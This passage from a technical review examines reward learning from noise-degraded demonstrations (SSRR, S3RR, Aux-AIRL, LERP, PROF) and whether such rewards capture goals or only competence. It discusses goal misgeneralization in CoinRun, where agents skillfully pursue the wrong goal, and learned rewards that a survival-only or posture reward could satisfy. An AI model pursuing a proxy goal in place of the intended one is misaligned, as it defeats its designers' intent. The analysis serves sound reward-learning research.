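A year after SSRR, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) proposed three alternatives to random actions for making a copied policy worse. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* presents them under the name S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression). They argue that noise does real damage only at important moments. For example, random actions matter much less while a robot is idle than in the middle of a maneuver.

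This problem is most serious at low noise levels. Suppose success depends on five particular steps of a run. At ε = 0.05, noise affects none of these steps in 77% of runs, but the noise ranking still places those runs below the clean ones. At ε = 0.3, the share of such runs falls to 17%.

Chen and colleagues also object that adding noise produces only part of the range of bad behavior. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is. Running backward gets a much lower return, but adding noise to a forward-running policy won't produce it.

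This second objection concerns what the learned reward encodes. Running backward takes about as much skill as running forward, so a backward runner is competent but has the wrong goal. Adding noise only makes a policy worse at pursuing the demonstrator's goal. If a clone runs forward at 1 meter per second, slows to 0.5 with some noise and stops with a lot, a reward for speed in either direction fits the ranking as well as a reward for forward speed. Adding a backward run at 1 meter per second, ranked last, would rule out the reward for speed in either direction.

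### Weaker copies instead of noisier ones

S3RR trains several AIRL policies on the same task and handicaps some more than others by giving them fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty that pushes the policy network's weights toward zero. It then uses the size of the handicap as SSRR uses the noise level, fitting an S-shaped curve and then a reward. The percentages below compare each agent's score with that of the best demonstration.

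| Handicap | Settings, from least to most handicapped | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah score | Ant correlation | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 10, 6, 3, 1 | 0.936 | 573 (46%) | 0.941 | 956 (61%) |
| Smaller networks | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 layers | 0.977 | 4,968 (399%) | 0.816 | 944 (61%) |
| Sparser weights | penalty of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0.996 | 8,022 (644%) | 0.741 | 952 (61%) |
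| Noise (SSRR) | 21 noise levels | 0.941 | 2,853 (229%) | 0.970 | 3,944 (253%) |

S3RR's best HalfCheetah agent scored nearly three times as much as SSRR's. However, the SSRR scores match those in the original SSRR paper, where the HalfCheetah agent learned from a single demonstration that scored 1,085 points. S3RR had up to ten demonstrations, the best of which scored 1,246, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data.

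On Ant, all three S3RR agents scored between 944 and 956, below the demonstrations' average of 1,298. Ant's reward, like Hopper's, normally includes 1 point per step for staying healthy, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. One would expect scores like these from agents that learned to stay healthy but hardly moved forward, though Chen and colleagues don't describe how the robots behaved. Chen and colleagues suggest that lower correlations may explain the failure. But the reward learned from fewer demonstrations had a correlation of 0.941, the same as SSRR's HalfCheetah reward, which worked well.

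The handicaps didn't always make the policies worse in the intended order. With sparser weights, the AIRL policy performed well at penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly at 10, so the policy that S3RR treated as the worst was one of the better ones. There were also few settings, and four or five averages can hardly test whether the S-shaped curve is right.

Policies produced by these alternatives still differ mainly in competence, since they all imitate the same demonstrator with varying success. However, they may differ in other aspects of competence than noise-degraded policies do. A policy from a tiny network has no noise added to its actions, so it can move smoothly and still make no progress. If the bad examples include such policies, smoothness predicts the ranking less well, and the reward network has to rely on something else. A handicapped policy could also run backward by accident,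 but the method doesn't ensure this.

Another source of worse behavior is recordings of an agent at different stages of training, which T-REX used. Tien and colleagues found that noise injection did at least as well as such recordings, but they compared the two only in Reacher. Their labels came from the true reward, so the comparison tests the variety of behavior in the data, not the accuracy of ranking behavior by noise level. It also doesn't show whether either source can separate goals from competence. An agent that trains on the true reward gets better at one goal, and its early versions are clumsy in much the same way as a noisy expert.

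### How much the noise curve matters

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, tested which steps SSRR needs. They first skipped the noise curve and fitted the final reward directly to AIRL's scores. The HalfCheetah agents scored from −334 to −248, worse than a motionless robot. The Hopper agents scored between 1,007 and 1,024, again about what a robot earns by staying up without moving forward. Yet the Hopper rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.82 to 0.94.

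They then tried three replacements for SSRR's S-shaped curve. In Hopper, a straight line scored 2,447 on average, a quadratic 1,630 and an exponential 2,529, compared with 1,917 for the S-shape. In HalfCheetah, the S-shape had the highest average score, but scores varied too much between runs to establish a difference.

Finally, they chose the curves by hand, without consulting AIRL's scores. In HalfCheetah, this raised the average from 1,149 to 3,376 for the S-shape and from 821 to 4,947 for the straight line. Hand-picked curves contain no information about the task except that more noise is worse, so the final reward can only get information about the goal from the behavior in the runs, as in D-REX. Cui and colleagues similarly suggest that SSRR and D-REX work mainly because "noisier is worse" pushes the learned reward in a useful direction.

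Their repetitions also indicate how reliable SSRR is. They trained an agent on each of three learned rewards, rather than only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. These agents averaged 1,149 in HalfCheetah and 1,917 in Hopper, well below the 2,853 and 3,298 in the SSRR paper. The three HalfCheetah rewards had correlations of 0.971, 0.955 and 0.969 with the true reward, but the agents trained on them scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699, respectively.

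The torque penalty can account for at most 600 of the 699 points lost in the last score, so the robot must have lost at least 99 by moving backward on average. Yet the reward it was trained on ranked noisy runs almost perfectly. Those runs did not have to include steady backward movement, so learning to rank them did little to make the network penalize it.

Cui and colleagues also built a simpler method, Aux-AIRL, which trains AIRL with an extra term that widens the gap in learned return between a policy and its noisier versions. Aux-AIRL reached 2,192 in HalfCheetah and 1,454 in Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for ordinary AIRL. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to improve on the demonstrator in both tasks because they share the objective of "running faster".

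A refinement from 2023 changes how much each comparison counts. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, keep D-REX's ranking loss but divide the difference between two learned returns by

√(log ε₁ − log ε₂)

where ε₁ is the higher noise level. A larger divisor means that the network needs a larger difference in returns to reach the same loss. The divisor is 0.83 for noise levels of 0.05 and 0.10, and 0.80 for 0.50 and 0.95. The two comparisons therefore count about equally, although the second covers a range nine times as wide. This suits tasks in which the first few random actions do most of the damage.

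Their method, LERP, had the highest average score on 10 of 12 MuJoCo and Atari tasks. They also checked how well the MuJoCo rewards correlated with the true return on runs by an agent better than the demonstrator. The table shows the correlations for three of the five tasks.

| Task | D-REX, noisy runs | D-REX, better agent | LERP, noisy runs | LERP, better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.907 | 0.899 |
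| Hopper | 0.987 | −0.909 | 0.990 | −0.624 |
| Walker2d | 0.944 | −0.069 | 0.949 | −0.122 |

In Hopper, both rewards ranked the noisy runs nearly perfectly but ranked the better agent's runs roughly backward. A reward for steady posture could produce this pattern, because random torques and faster hopping both upset a hopper's posture. A reward that peaks at the demonstrator's own speed could also produce it. The agents trained on these rewards still scored 1,541 and 2,809, compared with 973 for the clone. Chen and colleagues argue in the SSRR paper that a hopper must keep hopping forward to stay up. If so, even a reward for balance would lead to progress, which might explain the higher scores.

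### Noise as a test of a finished reward

Noisy runs can also help to judge a reward that comes from somewhere else. In PROF, a method from Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, a language model reads a description of the task and writes candidate rewards as program code. PROF then scores each candidate on two counts, which have equal weight:

- the share of trajectories in a fixed dataset that earn no more than the expert's trajectory
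- the share of noisy copies of the expert's trajectory that earn less than the original

Sun and colleagues make the noisy copies by adding Gaussian noise to the recorded observations and actions, without running the simulator again. The disturbances can't build up, so the noise never makes a hopping robot fall. They also leave the last step unchanged. That step often determines whether the expert reached the goal, so noise there could turn a recorded success into a failure or the reverse.

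This precaution is sensible, but it means the copies reach the same outcome as the original and differ only in how shaky the recording is. A reward for smooth movement could pass this half of the test without reflecting the goal. Even a survival reward of +1 per step can get a perfect score. PROF allows a small tolerance, which for positive returns sets the threshold slightly above the expert's return, so the survival reward passes every comparison as long as no trajectory in the dataset is longer than the expert's by more than the tolerance. The main safeguard against PROF choosing such rewards is the task description, which gives the language model the goal.

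Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, try to replace noise with a sequence of policies that is certain to improve. They begin with trajectories from an expert and from a worse policy. After cloning the worse policy, they repeatedly update it with

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert, and α controls the size of each update. Actions that the expert could follow up well become more likely. Wang and colleagues give a proof that every update increases the true return from every state until the policy matches the expert. They note that the guarantee weakens with too little data to estimate Q accurately.

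The guarantee of an automatic ranking can fail even when Q is exact, because an action that is right for an expert can be wrong for a beginner. In the bridge example from the discussion of theory, the expert always crosses safely, so Q is high for stepping onto the bridge. But a robot that acts at random will almost certainly fall once it is on the bridge, and the first updates send it there more often before it has learned to stay on. With α = 100, its expected return falls from −10 to −10.9, −11.9 and then −12.2 before it starts to rise.

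The experiments are still useful because they include rewards with a partly wrong goal. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a second objective to the true reward. In DoorKey, a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the bonus was for visiting a distractor cell. In HalfCheetah, it was for keeping the body at a certain height. They measured how closely each reward's ordering of the policies matched the automatic ranking, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (perfect agreement). They did this with their own sequence of policies and, in a version modeled on D-REX, with a clone given increasing noise.

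| Reward | DoorKey, noise | DoorKey, new method | HalfCheetah, noise | HalfCheetah, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| True reward, shaped | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for second objective | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for second objective | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

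In DoorKey, the noise ranking easily rejected a constant reward but didn't detect the second objective. The reward with the small bonus even scored higher than the true reward. That difference is probably measurement error, because the shaped reward also scored 0.08 higher, and shaping shouldn't change the ordering of policies. The differences among the first four rewards are all within an error of that size. In HalfCheetah, the noise ranking did penalize the bonuses, so it can sometimes detect a second objective.

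The new method detected the bonuses in both tasks using policies that also range from less to more skilled at a single goal, so variation in skill can sometimes expose a wrong objective. This may be because the weaker DoorKey policies wandered onto the distractor cell more often than the expert did. The test would miss a second objective that the expert satisfied more often than the weaker policies did.

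### Demonstrators who differ in skill

*Imitating the Imperfect* questions whether performance always falls steadily with noise, and instead uses demonstrators who already differ in how well they perform. Each of six demonstrators contributes 5,000 state–action pairs, a mixture of good and bad behavior in unknown proportions. A network learns to predict which demonstrator each pair came from. Because some demonstrators behave well more often than others, these predictions can also be used to identify which pairs belong together as good behavior. The final agent is then trained on a reward for behaving that way.

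When between 5% and 15% of each demonstrator's behavior was good, the Ant agent scored 5,932, while the data averaged 1,816. The good behavior scored 6,766, so the method recovered most of the best demonstrated performance but didn't exceed it. The paper doesn't test D-REX on the same data, so its criticism of the noise assumption has no experimental support.

The method can separate the two kinds of behavior but can't identify which is good, so an expert has to check a few pairs. Checking one pair worked about as well as checking five. D-REX instead uses the noise level to identify the better behavior.

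The paper argues that real mistakes have structure, unlike random actions, so its bad behavior comes from an early version of the agent that produced the good behavior. But both versions trained on the same true reward, so the demonstrators differ in skill and not in goal. The method doesn't seem to require them to share a goal. If the bad behavior came from an agent skilled at running backward, the network could probably separate it from the good behavior just as easily, and the expert's answer would then identify the goal.

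Language-model researchers have recently used differences in skill in a similar way. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, without checking which answers were better. The trained model matched a leading open model that had learned from much stronger models. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports similar gains in reasoning. But the labels can be unreliable. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) found that the larger model was right in only about 66% of the reasoning pairs where exactly one answer was correct, and that pairs from one family of models didn't help at all. A model can also extrapolate far beyond the difference it was trained on. In a small test, Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote about six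 bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then wrote 81 per answer, turning almost every word into a heading. The training data didn't show where more headings would stop being better, just as a noise ranking doesn't show where a cleaner or faster movement stops helping to achieve the goal.

### Skilled agents with different goals

Separating goals from competence requires equally skilled agents that pursue different goals in the same environment. The platform game CoinRun provides a well-known example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents in levels where the coin was always at the far right. As Chen, Toyer and Shkurti explain, such agents can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent may skillfully avoid the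 obstacles, run past the coin and reach the end of the level.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agents received it for collecting the coin. Tien and colleagues point out that this differs from learning a wrong reward, because the mistake in CoinRun arises while the agent learns its policy. But the resulting agent plays competently while pursuing the wrong goal, and noise injection fails to produce such agents.

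Suppose the coin is in a random place in each level, and experimenters have one agent that seeks the coin and another that runs to the right. They let each agent play 100 levels with and without noise. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Levels survived | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|
| Coin seeker, no noise | 95 | 90 |
| Coin seeker, ε = 0.3 | 50 | 40 |
| Right-runner, no noise | 95 | 10 |
| Right-runner, ε = 0.3 | 50 | 5 |

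Comparing the coin seeker with its noisy version can't distinguish a reward for coins from a reward for survival, because the noisy version does worse on both. Comparing the clumsy coin seeker with the skilled right-runner can distinguish them, because the right-runner scores higher on survival (95 to 50) and the coin seeker scores higher on coins (40 to 10).

Experimenters could use this comparison to test D-REX. They would learn a reward from demonstrations by the coin seeker and its noisy versions, without using any from the right-runner, and then check which of the two agents the reward scores higher. The coin would have to move between levels in the demonstrations as well, because otherwise seeking the coin and running right would look the same. They should also omit D-REX's start-time rule for Atari games. An agent is usually further to the right later in a level, so the rule could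 teach the network to reward running right even if the noise ranking didn't.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti write that the standard benchmarks, Atari and MuJoCo, cannot easily be used to test whether a learned reward depends on the wrong feature, so they built their own gridworld tasks. In one, the agent must fetch a key while another object lies nearby, and most keys in the training levels are yellow. In another, it must go to one particular door out of four, usually the one in the upper wall. It would be easy to train an agent that skillfully fetches the other object or goes to the wrong door. No study appears to have used such agents to test a reward learned from noise-degraded policies.

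The same agents could also supply training data. Brown and colleagues added recordings of an idle player as the lowest-ranked examples, and they could have added a skilled player with the wrong goal in the same way. This ranking can't come from the noise level, because the right-runner acts without noise. Someone has to judge that the coin matters and the right-hand wall doesn't, but that one judgment would be enough to label every pair that includes the right-runner.
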